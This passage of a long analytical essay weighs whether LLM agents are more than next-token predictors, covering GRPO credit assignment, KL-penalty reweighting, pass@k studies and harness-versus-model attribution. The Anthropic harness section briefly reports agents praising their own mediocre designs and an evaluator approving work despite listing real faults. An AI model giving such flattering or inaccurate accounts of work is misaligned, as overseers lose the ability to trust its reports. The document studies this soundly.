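Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the experiments below use, gets its baseline by running several attempts at the same task. If passing the tests scores 1 and failing scores 0, two passes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25. Each successful attempt then gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25, before some rescaling. In a successful run of 300 calls, all 300 become more likely, including one that opened the wrong file. In a failed run, 299 sensible calls become less likely along with the one that caused the failure. Training separates harmful calls from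 sensible ones only over many runs. A harmful call turns up more often in runs that fail, so the decreases in its likelihood outweigh the increases. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and training changes nothing.

Discounting makes training on long runs even harder. With a discount factor of 0.99 per call, a reward that arrives 300 calls later counts for about 5% of its full value, so the early calls get hardly any credit even though they may well have decided the outcome.

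Scoring each step would be better, but someone has to know what each step is worth. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried this on FrozenLake, a small grid game where they could calculate the exact value of every move. Rewards based on those values made the agent's results more stable, especially when it had few turns. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls where nobody can calculate such values, methods that estimate credit for each step did about as well as plain GRPO. A real software project is more like BFCL in this respect.

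### The original model, reweighted

The best reply to the policy view probably comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a model that pursues reward alone can lose its fluency. Dalvi examines one objective used in training on human feedback, which combines the reward, this penalty, and some ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. He concedes that the last term does train prediction and that the penalty is arguably a stand-in for prediction too. He claims only that developers do not train models *just* to predict.

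Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what the penalty implies. Let π₀ be the original model and *r* the reward. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of the logarithm below, and β sets its strength:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

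The distribution that maximises this is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal result of training is the original model with every text's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that treating a language model as a policy is the mistake, and that reinforcement learning isn't a good framework for this kind of training at all.

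Suppose the original model produces a correct fix in 1% of its attempts. A correct fix earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. The factor for the correct fix is *e*⁵, or about 148, and for everything else it is 1:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 148}{0.01 \times 148 + 0.99} \approx 0.60$$

The correct fix goes from 1% of attempts to about 60%. A fix that the original model gave zero probability would stay at zero, however good it was. Networks rarely output an exact zero, but a fix with a one-in-a-trillion chance would rise only to about 148 in a trillion, so it would almost never appear.

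*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run. The formula is exact only if each call has a fixed result, because an agent can reweight its own calls but not what the tools return. Reweighting can have a large effect on long runs. For example, a model that gets each call right 90% of the time will complete a task that needs 100 correct calls in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. Reweighting raises this to 0.4% with β at 0.2, and to 37% with β at 0.1. The trained agent would then regularly complete a task that the original model almost never completes, even though every correct call was already the original model's most likely choice.

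The result depends on the penalty, which developers can weaken or remove. At a β of 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, so a fix that the original model produced once in a billion attempts would appear in about a third of attempts. With no penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, and the proof behind the reply to the policy view no longer applies. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, however unlikely the original model made them. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and regard it as a defect, because they think a language model should keep its variety. It seems much less of a defect for a bug fix, where one good answer is enough.

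The original model still matters in practice because training starts from its weights and stops after a limited time. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties for moving away from the original model often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The model also learns only from attempts it makes, so a fix it never tries in training can't earn a reward, with or without a penalty.

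Training by reward can still reach unlikely answers. The formula treats each text separately, but a network uses the same weights for all texts, so rewarding one kind of success can make related attempts more likely. Some of those may succeed in ways that earlier attempts didn't. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

### Reweighting in a small model

Tsilivis and colleagues set up a case in which the reweighting is easy to follow. In their task, called parity, the model is given a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to output their product. Some training texts contain only the answer, while longer ones include the running product after each number. It is extremely hard for a network to learn to multiply 50 numbers in one step, but each step of the running product is easy to learn.

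The researchers trained small models from scratch on a mixture in which a quarter of the texts were long. After about ten million examples, the models were still right only half the time, no better than guessing, when they output the most probable token at each position. When the researchers switched to rewarding correct answers, accuracy rose to 100% after relatively few more examples.

The pretrained models already had the skill. When the researchers sampled from them at random, the models wrote long, correct solutions about a quarter of the time, which matched the share of such solutions in the training texts. Always choosing the most probable token hid this, because the models were more likely to stop after one token than to continue.

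Long attempts succeeded every time and short ones half the time. If training keeps only the successful attempts and repeats, the share *p* of long ones changes in each round to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the most probable output switches to the long solution once the share of long solutions passes one third. A share of 25% rises to 40% after one round, which is enough for the switch. A share of 1% takes six rounds to pass one third, and a share of zero stays at zero.

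After pretraining, these models forecast their training texts accurately. They wrote long solutions a quarter of the time because a quarter of the texts were long. After the reward stage, they wrote long solutions every time, which is a poor forecast of those texts but the right way to get the answer. This is a very clear example in favor of the policy view, but each long solution also followed a pattern from the training text, which fits the continuation view.

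The researchers assumed that the training text contains some correct demonstrations, so the parity result can't show what reward does without them. When they had models multiply seven-digit numbers and only a tenth of the texts showed the working, the models never learned the long method in pretraining, and reward training didn't fix this. The results were less clear-cut for Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with working. Reward training then quickly made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned on full working, and it kept improving after that. Its later solutions no longer looked like the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers suspect that by then it was drawing on its pretraining.

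### Success within k attempts

Researchers test whether training by reward adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They calculate pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, which measures reliability when *k* is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when *k* is several hundred.

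A hypothetical base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts, and its reward-trained version always solves one and never the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 1%. If each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the trained model still averages 50%, but the base model averages about 92%, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92.

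Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

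A base model might get some of those answers by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. Of 25 such problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much less of a concern because a solution has to pass every test.

They also checked whether the trained models were being held back by a penalty that keeps a model close to its original probabilities. In a controlled set of runs without the penalty, the base model still did better when given enough attempts. Adding a small penalty made success within 128 attempts much worse. At least in these experiments, the limit therefore probably comes from the attempts the model makes in training, not from the penalty.

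In one comparison, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model outperformed its base model even when many attempts were allowed, while training by reward added no such ability. This is a problem for the view that reward is what takes a model beyond prediction, because the model that improved had learned to predict another model's text.

These models had up to 32 billion parameters and wrote a single reply to each problem. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change the result. Researchers still disagreed in 2026. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached" by verifiable rewards. It attributes this to rewards that are too rare, too many possible actions, and models that learn only from their own attempts. It also credits one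 method with getting past those limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reward can take a model beyond its base if developers train it on a planned sequence of tasks, called a curriculum.

### Agents with several turns

The pass@k results for single replies may not apply to agents. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the film to learn whom to search for next. More attempts with only one search each cannot replace that second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches in each attempt. They compared a base model with 7 billion parameters to two versions trained on the same 200 problems, one by reward and the other by imitating expert search records.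 Each model had 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt where a search tool was available.

| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Base model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the base model fell further behind the reward-trained model as the number of attempts grew, unlike in the single-reply experiments. Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that training by reward extends what an agent can do on tasks with dependent steps.

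The evidence is rather thin for such a strong conclusion. On dependent searches, the reward-trained model solved five problems that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. On maths, which wasn't part of the training, it gained three and lost three, presumably by chance, so five against one is not much more than chance might produce. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 64 about half the time. Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also involves reweighting. They find that reward shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had, and that most of the improvement came from how it used the information it found rather than from what it searched for.

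Zhu and colleagues tested more kinds of task, including programming, database queries and tool calls, and also found the reward-trained model ahead as the number of attempts grew. But when the researchers allowed only a few turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

The researchers then put a small reward-trained model and its base model in identical situations and compared the quality of their next actions. The reward-trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, so on average reward training had not improved its individual steps. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the reward-trained model chose better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. Starting from the same errors in the programming task, it went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, against 22.9%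 for the base model.

Zhu and colleagues also used a benchmark of command-line tasks to measure the probability each model assigned to the other's behaviour. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But the trained model gave its own successful runs a probability typically about 10⁹⁹ times as high as the base model gave them. The ratio is this large because it applies to the exact wording of a run, including the reasoning, and small differences multiply over thousands of tokens. It therefore doesn't show that the base model would never succeed with different wording. It does fit the arithmetic of the 100 correct calls, in which reward leaves each step familiar and makes long sequences of such steps much more common.

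If this holds for larger models, each side is right, one about individual calls and the other about completed tasks. Each call in the record will look like the sort of thing the base model writes, but the base model might almost never finish the whole task. The Hacker News commenter who defended the label described reward as favouring certain continuations. That seems broadly right, but it isn't much of a reason to expect little from the trained model.

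### Imitating successful runs

If long tasks required reward training, a model that only practised predicting transcripts of long tasks shouldn't get much better at them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes such a model, a version of the language model GLM-4.6 trained further on 239 records of agents at work, with an average of 116 tool calls each. This training maximized the likelihood of the recorded actions, as in pretraining, with no reward term. The tasks came from chains of up to five related changes to real software projects, in which later changes extended or repaired earlier ones.

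Training GLM-4.6 to predict agent transcripts raised its average score on six tests from 0.441 to 0.475. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools, rose from 0.157 to 0.231. So an agent can get better at long tasks by learning to predict transcripts, which weakens the claim that reward is what matters.

*daVinci-Agency* is limited evidence against this view, because it used a score to select the training transcripts. All 239 were GLM-4.6's own attempts. The researchers had GLM-4.6 compare the code from each attempt with what the human developers had written, and discarded any attempt that scored below 0.8. The simplest reward method in the parity experiments also keeps a model's successful attempts and trains the model to predict them, so *daVinci-Agency* can accurately be described as either imitation or a single round of training by reward. GLM-4.6 was also already a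 capable agent, so the 239 transcripts improved an existing skill rather than creating one.

More imitation did not produce better results. GLM-4.6's average fell to 0.373 when the researchers trained it on 66,000 transcripts from a Claude model, and to 0.315 when they trained it on 2,786 transcripts from their own project, each covering an isolated change. Imitating expert records also reduced the number of dependent-search problems that the model could solve in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. Zhai and colleagues had constructed those records from annotated answers, whereas the imitation that helped in Yue and colleagues' comparison used a stronger model's full reasoning. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as whether the training objective contains a reward.

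### Beyond the trained tasks

The experiment by Zhai and colleagues, in which training on search left the maths result unchanged, gives some support to the Hacker News defender's claim that the gains from reward are narrow. However, it used 200 training problems and a small model, a much smaller scale than training at the large companies. The uneven transfer that Hu and colleagues found gives the claim weaker support.

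Training by imitation also transfers unevenly. After GLM-4.6 was trained on software projects, its score on simulated customer service rose from 0.675 to 0.707 for a shop but fell from 0.620 to 0.597 for an airline.

A reader of Boris the Brave's essay defended the old label, "next-token predictor". People who use it know about reinforcement learning, the reader wrote, but they think many of the models' weaknesses come from how large a part prediction plays in their development. The reader's examples were that models' skills depend heavily on the available data, and that models reproduce good existing solutions better than they create new ones. The defence is reasonable, but uneven skill is weak evidence for it. Someone who thinks of models as policies would expect the same unevenness, because a policy improves mostly on the tasks where its attempts get a score.

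## The view that the harness does much of the work

People who credit the harness think a run of several hundred tool calls shows what the model and the software can do together, and may show little about the model. They think the continuation view and the policy view are both wrong to treat a long run as evidence about the model. For example, the agent in the `page_count` chain recovered from its wrong edit because the harness ran the tests. Similarly, an agent that resumes a project after a context reset relies on notes and a version history that ordinary software keeps for it.

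The view has a slogan, "Agent = Model + Harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the slogan's popularity to a series of posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a review of the field, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version of the view. They argue that a language model is stateless, and that the harness turns it into a working agent by connecting its output to programs that run, files that persist and checks on the results. Both the model's reasoning and the reliability of this system therefore limit what agents can do. They add that models are often good at proposing the steps of a calculation but unreliable at carrying them out, so it helps to have the model write a program and let a computer run it.

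Fu and colleagues distinguish the model's own abilities, the infrastructure that developers supply, and the code that an agent writes for its own use, such as a temporary tool or a test. The agent's own code is hard to credit to the model or the harness alone. If a test written at call 40 exposes a mistake at call 90, the model wrote the test, but the harness kept and ran it.

The harness also affects what the model writes. In the formula for an agent's record, the model's factor was its probability for the next call given everything in the context. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBridge*, point out that the model sees only a version of the history that the harness has prepared. If *g* stands for this preparation, the factor becomes

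$$P_{\text{model}}(a_k \mid g(h_k))$$

The same model can make different tool calls after the same events when it runs in different harnesses, for example because one harness deleted an old error message. This is compatible with the continuation view, since the model may only be continuing the text the harness gives it.

### Marcus on Claude Code

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works so well because it combines a neural network with symbolic AI (traditional programs and explicit rules), not because Anthropic made the model larger. He has argued for 25 years that neural networks need this kind of help.

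Marcus's evidence comes from the leaked source code of Claude Code. One file, `print.ts`, is 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points and conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus describes it as pattern matching by IF-THEN rules. Neural networks are supposed to be good at matching patterns, so he infers that Anthropic wrote the rules by hand because a language model is too erratic when the pattern has to be right.

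The file's length doesn't show how much it contributes. Finding that out would require running the same model without it. Marcus also counts any call to a program as symbolic AI, which makes every agent a hybrid, even a simple loop that runs a command and returns the output. He is right that such a loop is indispensable, because a model can't execute tool calls without a harness. But even a perfect model would need one, and a feature that all agents share can't explain why Claude Code is better than the others.

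A narrower claim, that the elaborate software in Claude Code makes it better than a plain loop, is easier to test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes close to doing so. METR is a research organisation that estimates agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It then resampled the results many times to see how stable the ranking was. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two harnesses performed equally well.

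METR also compared Codex with Triframe, METR's own harness, with GPT-5 running in both. Triframe is more elaborate. Before every action, one session gives advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, and the difference wasn't statistically significant either.

These results are for two models working without a user, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. METR also considered its adaptations of the two products rough, although giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. A blog post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, attributes much of the recent change in agents' real-world abilities to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models, and faults METR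 for not testing them. Someone from METR replied in the comments that METR had tested both.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

A developer at Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the company's March 2026 follow-up post on harness design. The developer reported only a few runs and also judged the results.

The work began with web design, where agents most obviously praised their own mediocre designs. One Claude session built a page, and another clicked through it in a browser and graded its design, originality, craft and functionality. The first session then revised the page or started again, for 5 to 15 rounds. In one run, it built a conventional site for a fictional Dutch art museum, then replaced it in the tenth round with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors navigate through doorways. But some of the gain came from the wording of the prompt rather than from the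 feedback. The first-round pages were already better than usual because the first session's prompt contained the grading criteria.

To build whole applications, the developer combined a planner with a generator and an evaluator of this kind. The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One of these agreements, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's measures, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

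The developer then asked Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, once in the full harness and once as a single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games appeared on the screen and did not respond to any input, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable version, although the physics were rough and one level had a wall too high to jump.

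The planner had specified 16 features over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted, so the two runs weren't attempts at the same program. The comparison also doesn't show what the single agent could have done with 20 times the budget, for example by starting over 20 times and keeping the best result.

The developer contributed a good deal too. In early runs, the evaluator listed real faults and then approved the work anyway. The developer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, and needed several rounds of this to get reasonable grading. Part of what the harness supplied was therefore a person's judgement about software, written down for the model to use. (The agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler similarly depended on a test environment that a person had designed.)

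The later changes to the harness are better evidence for the model's contribution. With Opus 4.5, the developer could drop the context resets and run the whole build as one session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished a build. The developer removed one part at a time because an earlier attempt to remove many at once had made the results worse without showing which parts mattered.

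The new harness built a music production program in about four hours, for $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two of those hours without sprints. The developer kept the planner because the generator built less without it. The evaluator still found features that appeared in the interface but didn't work, such as audio clips that users couldn't move and a record button that didn't record. But on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. The developer expects harnesses to remain useful as models improve, but for harder tasks.

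### The same model in different harnesses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *LongHorizon-Harness*. Their harness divides a job among three roles. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece in a fresh context. An auditor then checks the work, and can view the files and the screen but not change them. Only facts that pass this check enter the record as completed work. The results below were all obtained with the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus.

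| Benchmark | Comparison harness | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench: 114 tasks that combine screen and command line | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks, three runs each | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0: 108 desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as much output |

The threefold improvement on OSWorld is a rise from three tasks to nine. That comparison is also less even than the other two, because the baseline worked only on the screen, one action at a time, while the new harness could also use the command line. In the other two, Claude Code was both the baseline and the executor inside the new harness.

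In one WeaveBench task, Qwen in plain Claude Code detected that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the failure went into the record, later executors collected the missing evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

Results like this support the claim that the arrangement matters, but they give little support to Marcus's explanation. The manager, the executor and the auditor were all sessions of Qwen. Ordinary software passed notes between them and prevented the auditor from changing anything, but the same neural network as before did the planning and most of the checking. Ma and colleagues also say that auditing cannot supply an ability the model lacks. The gains were smaller, or negative, on several kinds of short analytical task.

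*Harness-of-Harness* describes an outer loop of planning, coding and testing around existing coding agents. On three benchmarks with three harness-model pairs, the loop raised scores by an average of 52.25% after three iterations, and by at most 82.86%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% of tasks to about 30% would count as a 52% gain. Three iterations presumably use more computation than one, and a model often does better with more attempts in any harness.

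*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects. It runs the old harness with the new one's computing budget, and it runs the new harness with any shortcuts that exploit the benchmark switched off. The gain then splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = (S_{\text{old, same budget}} - S_{\text{old}}) + (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{new, no shortcuts}}) + \text{remainder}$$

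Only the part of a gain that extra computation can't explain is evidence of a better harness design. By this standard, the Terminal-Bench result for LongHorizon-Harness is more convincing than its larger gain on WeaveBench, because the harness improved its Terminal-Bench score while using fewer tokens.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one model in five off-the-shelf harnesses on the same command-line tasks, and the model's success rate ranged from 33.3% to 60.7%. The choice of harness also affects cost. According to Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, open models cost far more to run in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, a harness for command-line tasks, because the provider could reuse less of its earlier computation.

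### Too much structure

A more elaborate harness can also make an agent worse. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write plans of one to ten steps for 32 Terminal-Bench tasks and another model, GLM-5, carry them out. The pass rate rose as the plans lengthened to six steps, then fell. GLM-5 tried each task only once with each plan, so the exact peak may be partly due to chance. In a case study of one task, the agent succeeded when given only the first three steps of a plan, but when given the full plan it kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished.

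They explain this as a trade-off. If a harness prescribes the first *m* of *L* stages, each stage succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent can finish the remaining work alone with probability *r*, the chance of success is

$$q^m \times r(L-m)$$

Each prescribed stage leaves the agent less to do alone but adds a requirement that can go wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a job has ten stages, each prescribed stage goes right with probability *q* = 0.95, and a weak agent can finish *d* stages alone with probability $e^{-0.01d^2}$. For a stronger agent, that probability is $e^{-0.004d^2}$. Prescribing all ten stages raises the weak agent's success rate from 37% to 60% but lowers the stronger agent's from 67% to 60%. Both do better with a partial plan, the weak agent succeeding 64% of the time with seven stages prescribed and the stronger agent 71% of the time with four.

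Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where stronger agents did best with fewer prescribed stages. The simulated agents only added random numbers to reach a total, so the result is more about the mathematics than about language models, but it does fit the Anthropic developer's experience with sprints. Other additions can also fail, and memory scaffolds gave no benefit in some experiments on long tasks.

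### Different models in the same harness

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed often affects scores at least as much as changing the harness. Ma and colleagues quote results from the makers of WeaveBench, where five successive versions of OpenAI's models completed 1.8%, 6.1%, 18.4%, 22.8% and 33.3% of tasks in the open-source harness OpenClaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran five models in the Terminus 2 harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and scores ranged from 18.0% for the small GPT-5.4-nano to 64.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Switching the same models to HarnessBridge raised their scores by 0 to 4.5 points.

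Even a very good harness doesn't make up for a weak model. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search for better harnesses. With the harness this search found, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 37.6%, the highest of any agent built on that model. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 without any such search. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), also concludes that results on this benchmark don't support crediting the harness alone, although the gaps between harnesses are much larger than the usual margin of error.

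Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the harness or the model matters more. *How good is your harness?* finds that, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model. In a comparison on programming tasks cited by *Doc2Harness* (2026), the spread was 27.4 points across harnesses and 29.4 points across models. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which draws on many benchmarks, finds that the spread across models is 5.2 times as large as the spread across harnesses.

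These figures depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers included. Adding one very weak model makes the choice of model look more important, and adding one badly broken harness does the same for the choice of harness. The Harbor analysis compared only four harnesses, all established products or standard research tools. It also assumed that a given harness changes every model's performance by the same amount, which is far from true.

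### Why the credit does not divide

The WeaveBench figures include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in four harnesses:

| Tasks completed, out of 114 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (from Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex (from OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Moving from Codex to Claude Code raises Opus's score by 28 points and lowers GPT-5.5's by 20, so neither harness is better in general. Neither model is better in general either, as their averages over the two harnesses are close, at 27.2% for Opus and 25.0% for GPT-5.5.

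The usual way to divide credit is to split the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an interaction, which depends on the particular pairing. For the four scores in Claude Code and Codex, the model accounts for under 1% of the variation, the harness for about 3%, and the interaction for almost 97%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines the harness's share as the harness part plus the interaction. On these four scores, that share would be 99%. The model's share, defined the same way, would be over 97%. Both calculations are correct, but the two shares add up to almost 200% because each includes the interaction.

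The interaction can also reverse the effect of a supposed improvement. Terminus-KIRA is a more elaborate harness related to Terminus 2. The table gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) for the first two models and from HarnessBridge for the other two. Test conditions may have differed somewhat between the two sources, but each row comes from a single source.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Terminus-KIRA |
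|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.1% | 6.7% |

The elaborate harness helped the two strong models and hurt the two weak ones. If harnesses mainly supplied what models lack, one would expect the opposite. The results for LongHorizon-Harness fit that expectation better. On 17 WeaveBench games, it raised Qwen's average score from 0.524 to 0.733 and Opus 4.7's from 0.680 to 0.809. It also tripled Qwen's token use and cut Opus's by a third.

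Training probably explains part of the interaction. The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act* reports that OpenAI trained several of its Codex models on long coding sessions that match the Codex workflow, and that the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model on records of real use. A model trained this way learns the harness's conventions, such as how to edit a file or when to stop. Moving it to another harness removes conventions that its training relied on, so a low score there doesn't mean that the model's ability came from the first harness.

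Some developers now improve the model and the harness together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the researchers tested each proposed change to the harness by running the old and new versions four times each on 46 tasks. They kept the changes that helped, then trained the model on fresh runs in the new harness. The model's weights therefore depend on the harness, and the next changes to the harness depend on those weights.

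The model and the harness can also overlap. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model rewrites its own harness after reviewing its failures, while its weights stay the same. HarnessBridge makes part of the harness a small language model. That model decides which parts of the history to keep, shorten or drop, and can block a tool call if it can cite something in the history that suggests the call would be unproductive.

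### What a full comparison would show

A full comparison would run every model in every harness several times, on the same tasks and with the same budget. *MedicalHarness* uses a design of this kind, which separates the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction from chance differences between runs. A long successful run would be fairly good evidence about the model if the model's effect were by far the largest, but if the interaction were the largest, people could only draw conclusions about particular pairs of model and harness.

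*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banks' rules of conduct, for a total of 3,120 trials. Averaged over the models, accuracy varied little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But the choice of harness clearly mattered for two of the models and made no detectable difference to a third. One model ranked first when a second session reviewed its answers and last when it had to search for the rules itself. Even with 3,120 trials, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

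Scores for whole harnesses don't show which parts are responsible for the results. *Beyond the Model* (2026) therefore reports tests of a small harness built with parts that could be switched on and off. The tests used ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The gains came mainly from giving the model well-defined tools and controlling how it explored the code. The model still had to write the program and work out why a test failed.

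In a full comparison, the scores from the plainest harness, which only executes the model's calls and returns the results, would be the most useful for the dispute over continuation. In METR's test, Opus 4.5 did about as well in a harness of this kind, ReAct, as in Claude Code. ReAct still stored the history and ran the commands, so the result doesn't show what the model could do without external feedback. But ReAct has no planner, evaluator or list of features, so any planning and diagnosis in those runs came from the model.

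## The view that both descriptions are true at different levels

Even if the planning in METR's ReAct runs came from the model, developers had trained that model to predict text, and it produced its plans one token at a time. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two descriptions are compatible. In his view, prediction is the job that shaped the model, which leaves open what the model became while learning to do it.

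Alexander was responding to a familiar exchange. The journalist Kelsey Piper had written that models are more than next-token predictors, partly because developers also fine-tune them and train them on human feedback. Commenters replied that this later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on prediction. His argument doesn't depend on the later training, so if it is sound, it also applies to base models.

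### Alexander's levels

Alexander says nested processes produce both brains and language models. An outer process sets up a way of learning, in his account, and that learning then shapes the system.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
| How the system learns | By predicting the next piece of sense data | By predicting the next token |
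| What the learning produces | A model of the world, used in ordinary thinking | Probably also a model of the world |
| How the hardware does it | Neurons, such as cells that track location using doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Network activity, such as helix-shaped patterns that track position in a line of text |

He thinks the mistake is to apply a description that is true at one level to another. Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, but someone working out a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. A child may learn addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But a person doing a sum carries the one without feeling that they are predicting anything.

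His example from inside a model is how Claude decides where to break a line. A line break is a token, so this decision is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks the number of characters in the current line using helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space. Roughly, it compares that number with the expected line length by rotating one pattern against another. Training by prediction produced this method, but the method itself consists of measuring and comparing lengths.

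Alexander accepts two of the four claims about continuation, those about output and training, and rejects the one about mechanism. His argument shows that "developers trained it to predict text" doesn't imply "it can't plan or reason", since training favours any internal method that predicts well. It doesn't show that models do plan or reason. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended the essay in similar terms, saying it shows only that being "just a next-token predictor" is irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent. Alexander goes further and says that what prediction has produced looks like "good, normal thinking" in people and models alike, a claim that needs evidence from inside models.

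### The comparison with brains

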